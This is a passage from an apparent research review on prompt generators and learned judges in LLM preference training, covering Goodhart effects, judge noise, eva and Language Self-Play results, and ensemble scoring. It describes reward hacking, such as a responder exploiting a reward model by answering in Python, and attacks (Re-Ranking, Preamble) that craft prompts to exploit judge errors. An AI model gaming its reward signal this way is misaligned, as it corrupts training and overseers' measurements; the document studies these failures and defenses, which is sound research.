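Their theory contains a further quantity, p, that bears on generated prompts. It treats a prompt as a random subset of all possible responses, the ones that could answer it, and p is the share of responses that qualify. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt tell the judge more about others. The upper limit on the gain, in units of the standard deviation of true reward, is

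√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3. With p = 0.001 it is 6.4, so the data support a budget about half as large, and the limit on the gain drops by about 30%. If a prompt generator moves toward requests whose answers have little in common with the judge's training data, p is effectively lower for them, and a budget chosen for ordinary prompts could be too large. This extension is an inference. Aouad and colleagues say p isn't central to their analysis, and they drew their test and training prompts from the same dataset.

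The theory also assumes that the prompt is independent of the comparison data. This can hold for a fixed list of prompts, but not for a prompt generator rewarded by the judge's scores, because the comparison data shaped the judge, whose scores then shaped the prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much optimization is safe when prompts are selected too.

### Regressional Goodhart inside one preference pair

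Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a published taxonomy that divides the effect into four kinds, two of which matter most here. Extremal Goodhart covers failures on inputs far from the judge's training data. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score contains noise, even on ordinary inputs, because choosing the highest score partly means choosing the noise that raised it most.

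For a proxy score X̂ = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise, and both are normally distributed, their formula is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Only a fraction of a high score is real, and that fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Within a single prompt, d(x)² is the variance of true quality and s(x)² the variance of the noise. The averages cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, which leaves

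expected true gap = score gap × d(x)² / (d(x)² + s(x)²).

In the earlier example, the answers to prompt A really differ and the judge is accurate, while the answers to prompt B barely differ and the judge is noisy. With six answers to each prompt, the score gap between the two answers in a preference pair is the spread score.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score gap in the pair | 2.65 | 3.05 |
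| Fraction of the gap that is real | 0.917 | 0.007 |
| Expected true gap in the pair | 2.43 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the "chosen" answer is better | almost 100% | about 56% |

The winner of B's pair is nearly random. DPO uses only which answer the judge picked, so at the start of training a pair from B counts as much as a pair from A.

Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, just more slowly. They saw it fall, so they attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. This argument doesn't carry over to choosing between prompts, because their formula uses a single noise variance, while A and B have different ones. When judges are noisier on some prompts than on others, ordinary noise is enough to make the true gap fall as the measured gap rises, even if no prompt is strange or out-of-distribution.

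The same analysis suggests a limit to one proposed remedy, repeatedly retraining the reward model as the prompts change. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training covers a distance d in k stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Retraining reduces the loss from extremal Goodhart but not from regressional Goodhart. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, so a retrained reward model that was less noisy on prompts like B would do better.

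### How the share of noisy prompts grows

One bad pair does little harm. The concern is that systems like eva repeat the selection, each time rewriting prompts sampled in proportion to their spread scores. Suppose a large pool starts with equal numbers of prompts like A and prompts like B, and every rewrite inherits its parent's real spread and its parent's judge noise. Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 3.05/2.65, or about 1.15. After t rounds, B's share is

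1.15ᵗ / (1 + 1.15ᵗ).

| Rounds | Share of B | Average spread score | Average true gap in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 67% | 2.92 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 81% | 2.97 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 95% | 3.03 | 0.15 |

Over ten rounds, the average true gap that the responder learns from falls by 60%, even though the average spread score rises by 4%, which looks like slow, healthy progress. With an error-free judge, the ratio would move in the opposite direction by a factor of ten each round, and B would almost disappear after two rounds.

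Greedy selection, which takes only the highest-scoring prompts, shifts the pool toward B faster. If it ranked prompts by their expected spread scores, it would choose only B prompts in the first round. In practice the ranking is noisier because each spread score comes from a few answers. If the system scored six answers per prompt and kept the top tenth of the pool, about 70% of the prompts it chose would be B. That is still a larger increase in B's share than proportional sampling produces in five rounds. This may partly explain why Ye and colleagues got somewhat better results from sampling than from greedy selection when prompts were also rewritten, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judge noise.

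The result depends heavily on how often rewrites inherit their parent's type. If a rewrite is equally likely to be A or B regardless of its parent, B makes up 54% of the selected parents and half of the rewrites in every round, so its share doesn't grow. If half the rewrites keep their parent's type and the rest are random, B's share among the rewrites levels off at about 54%. If 80% keep it, the share levels off at about 63%. Some noise is probably inherited, since a rewritten request for a poem is usually still a request for creative writing, and a judge that is erratic on one will often be erratic on the other. But a rewriter that adds clear requirements might make an answer easier to judge. Anyone running such a system could measure how much noise is inherited by comparing the judge's errors on parents with its errors on their rewrites.

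The example also holds A's real spread constant, which makes the process look better than it is. If training halves the standard deviation of true quality among A's answers, A's expected spread score drops to 1.48, and each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by about 2.1. B would then go from 50% to 81% in two rounds instead of ten. Rewriting is meant to make A harder, which could counteract this.

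Selecting prompts by judge scores can still help training a lot. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, ranked prompts by how much the judge's preference probability, σ(r₁ − r₂), varies across pairs of answers. Training on high-ranked prompts produced better models than training on random ones. With the original labels of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, training on the top 10% of prompts worked better than training on all of them. Selecting by this variance also worked better than selecting by the largest score gap, even when the ranking used smaller reward models.

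B would still rank above A on this measure, because the noise makes its score differences larger. Guo and colleagues support the measure by proving that the size of the DPO update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. This bound explains why low-variance prompts teach little, but it doesn't rule out large updates in the wrong direction. When they extend the bound to variance measured by a separate reward model, they have to add an error term that includes the largest gap between that model's scores and the true rewards.

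The source of the labels also matters. With the original UltraFeedback labels, one source ranked the prompts and another decided which answer was better, so the ranking model's errors didn't automatically become training labels. In eva, the judge whose scores make a prompt look informative also labels its pair of answers. Guo and colleagues selected prompts only once, from a fixed pool, so their results don't test accumulation over repeated rounds.

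Badly distorted prompt selection may not harm the final model much. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two definitions of difficulty in training with checkable answers. One removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%, yet the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The experiment wasn't sensitive enough to show that the models were equally good, and it didn't use a learned judge. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 60% fall in the table would cause a similarly large fall in performance.

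### What changes when prompts are optimized too

Gao and colleagues varied only the answers in their experiments. A prompt generator varies the prompts too, and choosing the highest-scoring of n prompts is itself best-of-n sampling, with the generator's reward as the proxy. This creates some problems that a fixed set of prompts doesn't have.

The prompts can fall outside the reward model's training distribution. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the prompts differ from those in training, from response shift, where the prompts are similar but the answers come from a different source. In its experiments, reward models lost accuracy on data from new sources. Accuracy dropped more for the implicit reward model, which scores answers by a ratio of probabilities from a DPO-trained model, than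 for a separately trained reward model.

Prompt shift may be the milder of the two. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on summaries of English texts, then translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The figures show how often the model picked the preferred summary.

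| Input to the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompts and responses | 72.3% |
| Translated prompts only | 70.3% |
| Translated responses only | 65.7% |
| Both translated | 64.4% |

A two-point loss is small. Using a separately trained reward model, Lin and colleagues likewise found that two rounds of training on prompts new to the reward model still raised a small responder's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9%. However, neither group chose its prompts to produce reward-model errors. An average loss of two points could include much larger losses on a few types of prompt, and a prompt generator is rewarded for finding those. Prompt shift also tends to cause response shift, because new prompts draw out new kinds of answers. When LeVine and colleagues scrambled the prompts completely, accuracy fell less than they expected, which suggests that the reward model was not fully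 using the prompt. Such a reward model could easily miss whether an answer meets an unusual requirement.

The responder's KL penalty doesn't restrain any of this. The total distance of prompts and answers from their starting distributions splits exactly into two parts:

KL(prompts and answers) = KL(prompts) + average KL(answers, given the prompt).

The usual penalty and the one in eva's training objective both cover the second part. Both compare the responder with its frozen copy on whatever prompts appear, so replacing every prompt adds no penalty if the responder answers the new ones as its frozen copy would.

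A penalty on the generator, like the one in Language Self-Play, adds the first part, but a small change in prompts can still be harmful. Going from 50% to 81% B in the example above is a KL divergence of only 0.20. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 points, while the average spread score rises by 0.12. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about responses, that a well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behavior with only a small KL divergence.

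Changing the prompts during training also makes the results harder to interpret. A falling average judge score is a warning that the responder has got worse if the prompts are fixed, but it looks like success if a generator is rewarded for low averages. If the average drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the prompts may have become harder, the responder may have deteriorated, or the generator may have found requests for which the judge scores responses too low.

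Suppose training has made the responder worse at some type of request, and the judge scores its answers lower. The generator then gets more reward for prompts of that type and writes more of them. The extra practice should repair the weakness if the judge ranks the answers correctly, but may make it worse if the judge ranks them badly. If the weakness does get worse, the scores will keep falling and the generator will write still more of the same prompts.

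*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on what a low average score means. It measures the difficulty of existing prompts, with no generator, by the average score of ten answers to each prompt. This measure seems to track real difficulty, because GPT-4o's difficulty labels agreed with it in more than 85% of cases. But the hardest quarter of the prompts was less useful for training. Training on it raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training on equal-sized samples of easier prompts raised it to 29.5% on average. Leaving out the hardest quarter also gave slightly better results than training on all the prompts.

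The model may have learned less from those prompts because they were too hard for it, or because the judge ranked its answers badly. Xiao and colleagues did not measure which. A stronger model showed almost no difference, at 34.3% against 34.8%, which suggests that difficulty was the main cause. But the stronger model also wrote different answers for the judge to rank, so this evidence is not conclusive.

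Finally, the responder trains on the prompts that the generator picked. If the noise on B comes from a preference for bullet points, the labels are almost random with respect to quality but quite consistent in favoring bullet points. The responder learns the same habit from each such pair, and because it uses the same weights for every prompt, the habit can spread to prompts where the judge used to be accurate. The formulas suggest that Gao and colleagues' gold score would peak earlier and lower than on a fixed set, since the selected prompts have the most judge error to exploit. This remains a prediction, because neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues trained a prompt generator, and their curves don't show how much earlier the peak would come.

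## What training runs and controlled experiments show

Kuba and colleagues found that some of their Language Self-Play runs eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". Nobody designed these runs to fail, so they are directly relevant to unprompted drift, but the published account is only a paragraph long.

In the one example Kuba and colleagues give, described earlier, the responder exploited a reward model from OpenAssistant by answering most queries in Python. High scores raise the responder's reward and lower the generator's, so a generator that optimized its own reward would have moved away from prompts where the Python trick worked. Kuba and colleagues published no prompts from the failed runs and didn't say how many runs failed, so the generator's part in them is unknown.

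A fixed set of prompts might have led to the same problem. Kuba and colleagues report that with the OpenAssistant reward model, higher reward did not bring better results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions. This held for all their methods, including ordinary GRPO on an existing dataset, which used no prompt generator. They then switched to a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found very reliable.

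Three published prompts come closer to showing drift in the generator. After 500 iterations, it produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in student-led projects. After 1,000, it produced an instruction to "follow these steps" to build a submarine that could dive to 100 meters on one 12-liter scuba tank, but the prompt included no steps. After 1,500, it produced a request for a new programming language, a cross between Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The responder described both later tasks as extremely difficult if not impossible, but attempted both. Its submarine answer put the pressure at 100 meters at about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

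Rewarding a prompt generator for low average scores would favor this kind of shift from hard prompts to impossible ones. Still, three examples picked for publication are weak evidence of a trend, and the reward model's scores for them are not included.

### Adding a second score for quality

To keep the game from degenerating, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each prompt and answer and gives up to seven points, one per criterion. Two criteria concern the prompt, which must contain an identifiable task and a clear, specific instruction. The other five concern the answer. The responder's reward becomes the sum of the reward model's score and the quality score, and the generator's reward becomes

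−V(q) + V_Q(q),

where V_Q(q) is the average quality score of the answers to prompt q. With this in place, Kuba and colleagues found that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

A meaningless prompt fails the first two criteria, so nonsense now pays less. The change does little about a reward model that is too harsh on one topic. Suppose that both scorers measured the same quality on the same scale, each with its own prompt-level bias, b(q) for the reward model and b_Q(q) for the frozen copy. Apart from noise, the generator's reward would then be

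V_Q(q) − V(q) = b_Q(q) − b(q).

True quality cancels out of the difference between the two scores, so the generator earns the most on prompts where the frozen copy scores answers too high and the reward model scores them too low. In the real system, the scorers use different scales and criteria, so the cancellation is only partial. But if the reward model scores answers about tax law 0.4 too low, the generator still earns an extra 0.4 for every tax-law prompt.

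The quality score's measured benefit was small at first. Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Ties count separately, so the untrained model's win rate against itself is one third. After self-play, the win rate was 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it. With 805 questions, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the half-point difference could easily be chance.

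The gap was wider in a second experiment, which started from a model that GRPO had already brought to 40.9%. Further self-play raised this to 43.1% with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0% without it. The better run still did worse on Koala, a collection of chatbot-style queries, probably because the generator's prompts had a structured style. All these runs used the Skywork reward model, so they don't show whether the quality score would have stopped the Python habit, which arose with the OpenAssistant reward model.

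### How much eva gains from choosing prompts

The published runs of eva include more controls. Ye and colleagues started from gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. It had a win rate of 41.3% on Arena-Hard, where a newer GPT-4 model compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. One round of DPO on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback raised the win rate to 51.6%.

The next round used eva. The responder wrote six answers to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM scored them. Eva sampled a quarter of the prompts in proportion to the gap between their highest and lowest scores, and a language model rewrote them several times, adding constraints or reasoning steps, or changing the subject. The new training set was 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals. Training on this set brought the win rate to 60.1%, about the same as the 59.8% from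 training on 10,000 new human prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, the same round gained only a third of a point.

The table shows what happened when Ye and colleagues changed how they chose the prompts to rewrite.

| Prompts favored for rewriting | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point, before this round) | 51.6% | 55.01% |
| Small max − min | 52.3% | 53.84% |
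| High variance of scores | 54.8% | 54.58% |
| Low average score | 56.7% | 55.04% |
| None (uniform selection) | 57.5% | 53.43% |
| High average score | 58.5% | 55.01% |
| Large max − min, highest first | 59.5% | 54.52% |
| Large max − mean, sampled | 60.0% | 56.01% |
| Large max − min, sampled | 60.1% | 55.35% |

Most of eva's 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard came from training on rewritten prompts, since uniform selection alone gained 5.9 points. Choosing prompts by spread score added the other 2.6. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and retraining with another random seed would add more variation. The rewriting method mattered about as much as the selection method. Ye and colleagues got win rates between 57.2% and 60.6% with three other rewriting methods.

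Favoring small spreads eliminated almost all of the gain, a difference too large for the choice of test prompts to explain. This is consistent with spread scores carrying real information, because a pair whose scores barely differ will usually differ little in quality too. But the result only shows that the smallest spreads make poor training data, while judge noise is a concern for the largest ones.

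Variance and range measure nearly the same thing, so the low result for variance may not be evidence of noise. If six scores have range R, their variance is between R²/12 and R²/4, so a prompt whose range is more than 1.73 times another's must also have the larger variance. Ye and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two measures, which is hard to reconcile with these limits unless most prompts in their sample had similar ranges.

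Judge noise raises both variance and range, so it doesn't explain why selecting prompts by variance did 5.3 points worse than selecting them by range. The explanation suggested earlier, that variance concentrates selection on extreme prompts, isn't enough either, because taking the prompts with the largest ranges first concentrates selection even more and still reached 59.5%. Chance may explain much of the gap, since variance beat uniform selection by more than a point on AlpacaEval 2.

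Sampling and greedy selection are just as hard to tell apart. When Ye and colleagues trained on the selected prompts without rewriting them, greedy selection led by 56.1% to 55.3%. With rewriting, sampling led by 60.1% to 59.5%. Inherited judge noise would produce this pattern, but both gaps are well within the sampling error.

### Whether eva's prompts had drifted

Prompts that drift toward the reward model's errors should eventually lower response quality, but quality did not fall in three rounds of training with eva. Arena-Hard win rates went from 60.1% to 62.0% and then 62.2%, compared with 59.8% and 61.2% for two rounds on new human prompts. GPT-4, which judges Arena-Hard, was not used in training, so these results are a partial check on the reward model, though the two may share some preferences.

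Three rounds may be too few for the problem to appear. In the earlier worked example, with one accurately judged and one noisily judged type of prompt, the noisy type would grow from 50% to only about 60% of the pool in three rounds. A decline in win rate would also not necessarily be caused by the prompt generator. When Ye and colleagues trained on 20,000 human prompts per round without eva, the win rate fell from 53.2% to 47.0% in the second round.

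The gains weaken over rounds. The paper lists four possible reasons, but its experiments don't distinguish between them. One is that the reward model may score answers less accurately as the prompts move away from its training data, which would also distort the measure of how informative a prompt is. The others are outdated training signals, a model that gradually loses its ability to learn, and prompts that become too hard for the responder.

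A comparison of reward models comes closest to testing whether reward model quality matters. Replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the Arena-Hard result from 60.1% to 60.3% and AlpacaEval 2 from 55.35% to 56.12%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, from 8.90 to 8.75. With SPPO, another training method, a larger reward model improved all three benchmark results. Ye and colleagues conclude that eva benefits from better reward models. But eva's reward model also labels the preference pairs, and better labels alone could explain the improvement. Running uniform prompt selection with each reward model would have shown how much of the improvement came from better-chosen prompts.

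Ye and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate 10,000 prompts from each round on a scale of 1 to 5. Average complexity rose from 2.90 for the original prompts to 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98 over three rounds, and average quality rose from 3.18 to 3.59, 3.63 and 3.73. The prompts were clearly not nonsense, but Gemini did not rate the reward model's scores, and a reward model can misjudge responses to sensible, demanding prompts. Complexity would probably have risen with uniform selection as well, because the rewriting instructions asked for harder prompts.

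The prompts shifted toward mathematics and coding over the rounds. This could be healthy, since answers to such prompts are often plainly right or wrong and so differ widely in real quality. Ye and colleagues found better ratings for mathematics, coding and reasoning on MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy barely changed, going from 24.56% to 24.26% with DPO and from 24.79% to 25.40% with SPPO.

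### Why low-scoring prompts train worse

In Eva's table, favoring prompts with high average scores also did better on Arena-Hard than uniform selection, and favoring low averages did worse. The differences are small, but Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in a study designed to examine it. As described earlier, a Tulu 3 model improved less when trained on the lowest-scoring quarter of their prompts than on equal-sized samples of the rest. The same was true of Mistral 7B, which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.0% with the low-scoring quarter and 28.6% with the others.

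Performance also rose steadily from the lowest-scoring quarter of prompts to the highest. Training on only the top 30% of prompts by average score took Tulu to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the whole dataset and 33.5% for a random 30%. The 30% optimum was found on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so some of the gain may come from tuning to the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on the top 30% scored only 1.3 points higher than the one trained on the full dataset.

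A low-average reward discourages a generator from writing these prompts. If the result carries over to generated prompts, Language Self-Play and J-Zero reward their generators for writing the least useful ones. It is still unclear whether those prompts are too hard or badly judged.

Several of the findings suggest that the ranking reflects real difficulty. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings largely agreed with it, and so did a second reward model, ArmoRM, which was trained on different data with a different loss. The rank correlation between the two reward models was about 0.72. Of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the lowest quarter under one model, more than 9,400 were also in the lowest quarter under the other, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. A harsh bias in only one reward model would not produce this much overlap, but a bias shared by both could, and both are built on 8-billion-parameter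 Llama 3 models.

None of this tests the ranking of answers, which DPO learns from. GPT-4o rated 200 questions from each quarter without judging any answers. Two reward models can also give a prompt's answers similarly low average scores and still be unreliable at identifying the best one.

Xiao and colleagues tried to rule out poor chosen answers as the explanation by having the reward model pick the best of twenty answers to the hardest prompts instead of the best of five. Results got slightly worse, at 33.6% and 33.2% in two versions, compared with 34.4% for ordinary training. They take this as evidence that the model's capacity is the limit. But poor chosen answers could also explain the result, because the same reward model made the choice, and if it can't rank the answers to these prompts, picking from twenty mostly selects an answer with a larger scoring error.

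The results of a second attempt are harder to explain by bad judging. Xiao and colleagues took the chosen answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model whose answers are probably better regardless of how the reward model scores them. One version matched ordinary training at 34.4%, and the other fell to 26.1%. If wrongly labeled pairs were the whole problem, better answers should have helped, although the Tulu model may have learned poorly from text so unlike its own. The stronger responder's very small gap between hard and easy prompts also points toward difficulty as an explanation, with the reservation given earlier.

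Difficulty probably explains more of the result than judge error does, but the continued rise all the way to the easiest quarter casts some doubt on this. If prompts just beyond the responder's ability taught the most, the best results should have come from the middle of the range. The reward model may rank answers more accurately on prompts where it gives high scores, perhaps because those prompts look more like its training data. Re-ranking pairs from the hardest and easiest quarters with a gold judge could test this. Without that test, the result can't be used to estimate how many low-scoring prompts are merely badly judged.

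### Choosing prompts because the judge is wrong

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, used a gold judge, GPT-5, to make training fail. They studied models that judge their own answers. In each round, the model writes five answers per prompt, scores them, and trains on preference pairs based on those scores. Most of the experiments used questions from SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset, with a verdict of safe or unsafe for each answer. Answer quality is the share of answers that GPT-5 accepts.

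Both of their attacks change only the prompts. The first, Re-Ranking, starts from a disagreement score for each prompt,

κ(x) = (1/K) × Σ |o(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yᵢ)|,

where o is GPT-5's verdict on answer yᵢ, r is the model's own verdict, and K is the number of answers. With verdicts of 0 or 1, κ is the share of answers on which the two disagree. If they disagree on three answers out of five, κ is 0.6. The attack adds a little random noise to each score and draws 3,000 training questions, favoring those with the most disagreement.

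Re-Ranking selects directly for judge error by comparing r with the gold judge's verdicts. None of the generator rewards described so far can do this, because they depend only on r.

The second attack, Preamble, trains a language model (the attacker) to write a short text that goes in front of each prompt. The attacker writes ten preambles for each of 3,000 prompts. Zhu and colleagues discard any that change GPT-5's verdict on the answer, then use DPO to teach the attacker to prefer the preamble that raises the model's own score most over the one that raises it least. Because the attacker is a prompt writer trained on judge error, it is the closest example in these four studies to a generator that deliberately exploits its judge. However, it pushes scores upward, and if all the scores rose together, neither a reward for low average scores nor one for the spread between scores would increase.

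The results need to be compared with training without an attack. The table gives answer quality after three rounds of SRLM, the basic form of self-rewarding training, and CREAM, which gives less weight to preferences that change between rounds.

| Model, task and method | Start | No attack | Re-Ranking | Preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety, SRLM | 88.6% | 45.4% | 39.9% | 32.1% |
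| Llama-3.2-3B, safety, CREAM | 88.6% | 56.4% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, general knowledge, SRLM | 62.4% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning, SRLM | 32.2% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 26.5% |

The small Llama model fell from 88.6% to 32.1% under Preamble, but it lost 43.2 points even without an attack. Preamble added 13.3 points to that loss, and Re-Ranking added 5.5. With CREAM, Re-Ranking added less than two points. The attacks have a clearer effect on models that otherwise improve. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 89.9% to 92.2% in ordinary safety training but fell to 74.5% under Re-Ranking, a difference of 17.7 points between the two outcomes.

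The small model's decline without an attack is a kind of unprompted drift, but it did not involve a prompt generator. The questions were the ordinary ones from the dataset, while the model that both answered and judged them changed.

### Agreement with the gold judge

To explain why some runs collapse, Zhu and colleagues measure self-reward fidelity, the agreement between the model's verdicts and GPT-5's on the model's current answers. When verdicts are 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree, or 1 minus the average κ for the same prompts and answers. Llama-3.1-8B started at 84.8% and the smaller Llama model at 71.8%.

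Another experiment changed the agreement with GPT-5 directly and left the prompts alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped a random share of the verdicts that matched GPT-5's. Flipping 5% lowered agreement to 80.6%, but answer quality still rose by 0.3 points over three rounds. Answer quality fell by 6.1 points with 10% flipped, and by 13.3 points with 15% flipped, which left 72.1% agreement. With 80% flipped, final answer quality was 11.6%. In the opposite test, correcting wrong verdicts raised it to 95.6%.

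Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller model improved consistently only after they corrected enough verdicts to bring its initial agreement to about 80%. Its own verdicts started well below that level, which would explain its collapse without an attack. The researchers warn that the threshold depends on the model and the task.

Agreement is a crude measure of a judge because a useless judge can score well on it. GPT-5 accepted 89.9% of the larger model's initial answers, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 89.9% of the time. That is more often than the model's own verdicts agreed with GPT-5, but the judge's approvals would have given no information about which answers were better.

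In the collapsed runs, the models may have come to approve almost everything they wrote. If a judge approves every answer, agreement equals answer quality exactly. After three rounds of SRLM, the small Llama model had 45.4% answer quality and 44.4% agreement without an attack, and 32.1% and 31.9% under Preamble. These near-equal figures suggest this but don't prove it. They also mean that falling agreement is partly a restatement of falling quality and not a separate cause.

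High agreement did not guarantee good answers either. On general-knowledge questions with CREAM, Qwen-3-4B had 87.7% agreement after Re-Ranking, but its answer quality ended slightly below where it started and eight points below the result without an attack.

### What changes when the judge is frozen

In self-rewarding training, bad labels can teach the responder to give worse answers and, because the judge has the same weights, can also make its next verdicts worse. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating the label-flipping experiment with a judge frozen at the starting checkpoint. The two versions differed only after the first update. The table gives the loss in answer quality, in points. The first-update figures were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

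| Initial agreement | First update | Later rounds, judge changes too | Later rounds, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 0.5 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| 17.0% | 29.5 | 48.8 | 6.0 |

When the labels were moderately bad, nearly all the damage came from the judge changing along with the responder. When most labels were wrong, the first update alone did serious harm, and a changing judge made it much worse.

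The explanation that Zhu and colleagues offer is about the direction of the updates. Let L be a loss that falls as the model's verdicts get closer to the gold judge's, with gradient g, and let h be the gradient that the self-made labels produce for the answers. If g and h point in similar directions, training on answers also improves judging. If their inner product is −γ or lower, with γ > 0, an update with learning rate η makes judging worse whenever

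0 < η < 2γ / (β‖h‖²),

where β limits how fast g can change as the weights move. The proof covers a single update, and Zhu and colleagues leave collapse over many rounds to future work.

Eva and Language Self-Play both use a separate, fixed reward model, so this feedback can't occur in them. Even the quality score in Language Self-Play comes from a frozen copy. The runs in which Zhu and colleagues combined a frozen judge with Re-Ranking are more informative for these systems. Llama-3.1-8B finished at 87.7%, 2.2 points below its starting quality, compared with a 15.4-point loss when the judge changed too. Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round and was at 79.4% after the third.

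Even when the prompts were selected with a gold judge's help to maximize judge error, a fixed judge limited the loss to between 2 and 7 points, and the loss did not keep growing. This is somewhat reassuring about systems like eva, but it comes from only two models on one task over three rounds, and a trained generator could keep writing new prompts as the responder changed. A fixed judge can also be exploited in longer training, as happened with the reward model behind the Python habit, which was fixed throughout.

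### Protecting a judge that shares the responder's weights

Freezing the judge also prevents it from improving. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that lets the judge change but slows the changes that training on answers would cause. They take 16 question–answer pairs as probes and compute, for each, the log-probability of a "safe" verdict minus that of an "unsafe" one. The gradients of these 16 numbers show which directions in weight space would alter the verdicts. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the defense replaces each update u with

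u − αQ(Qᵀu).

With α = 0.5, the method removes half of the part of the update that would change the probe verdicts and leaves the rest unchanged. The probes need no gold labels, and the extra computation added about 2.4% to training time for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Llama-3.1-8B, safety, after three rounds | No attack | Re-Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding training | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Projection defense | 91.9% | 85.2% |
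| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

For this model, freezing the judge worked better than the projection under attack and slightly worse without one. For Qwen-2.5-7B under Re-Ranking, the projection did better, at 81.7% against 79.4% for the frozen judge. The defense helped the small Llama model most, which finished ordinary training at 84.4% with it and 45.4% without it. Under Preamble, the same model reached 66.6% with the defense and 32.1% without it, so even the defended model ended far below its starting point of 88.6%. These figures come from single runs, and Zhu and colleagues caution that differences of less than a point may not be meaningful.

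The projection removes changes to the judge whether they are good or bad. Zhu and colleagues sorted the removed parts of the updates using gold labels, which the defense does not use. Under Re-Ranking, 76% of what it removed, measured by squared length, would have made the verdicts less accurate, and 15% would have made them more accurate. Without an attack, the shares were 40% and 45%, so the defense removed slightly more useful change than harmful change. Where the reward model has its own weights, as in eva and Language Self-Play, training the responder does not change the judge, so the projection is unnecessary.

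## Judge ensembles and penalties for disagreement

Freezing a judge stops training from making it worse, but doesn't fix the errors it already has. A common response is to score each answer with an ensemble, which is a group of judges. If one judge overrates an answer, the others may not, and a wide gap between their scores suggests that at least one is wrong.

The main studies of ensembles keep the prompts fixed and look at how to reward the responder. Some of their results carry over to prompt generators, but the most cautious ways of combining scores can reward a generator for prompts on which the judges disagree.

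### Combining several scores

Suppose five judges score an answer 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of reducing such scores to one number:

- The **mean** is 0.68.
- The **minimum** is 0.2.
- **Mean minus uncertainty** subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance here is 0.058, so λ = 0.5 gives 0.65. Other versions subtract the standard deviation, 0.24, which gives 0.44.

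If a second answer gets 0.6 from all five judges, the mean ranks the first answer higher and the minimum ranks the second higher. The minimum is safe as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the answer, but one overly harsh judge can give a good answer a low score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases of one formula,

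pessimistic score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the judges' scores r. For the five scores above, β = 1 gives 0.65, β = 0.1 gives 0.36 and β = 0.01 gives 0.22. Very large values of β give the mean and very small ones the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), so λ is 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, which leaves no extra constant to tune.

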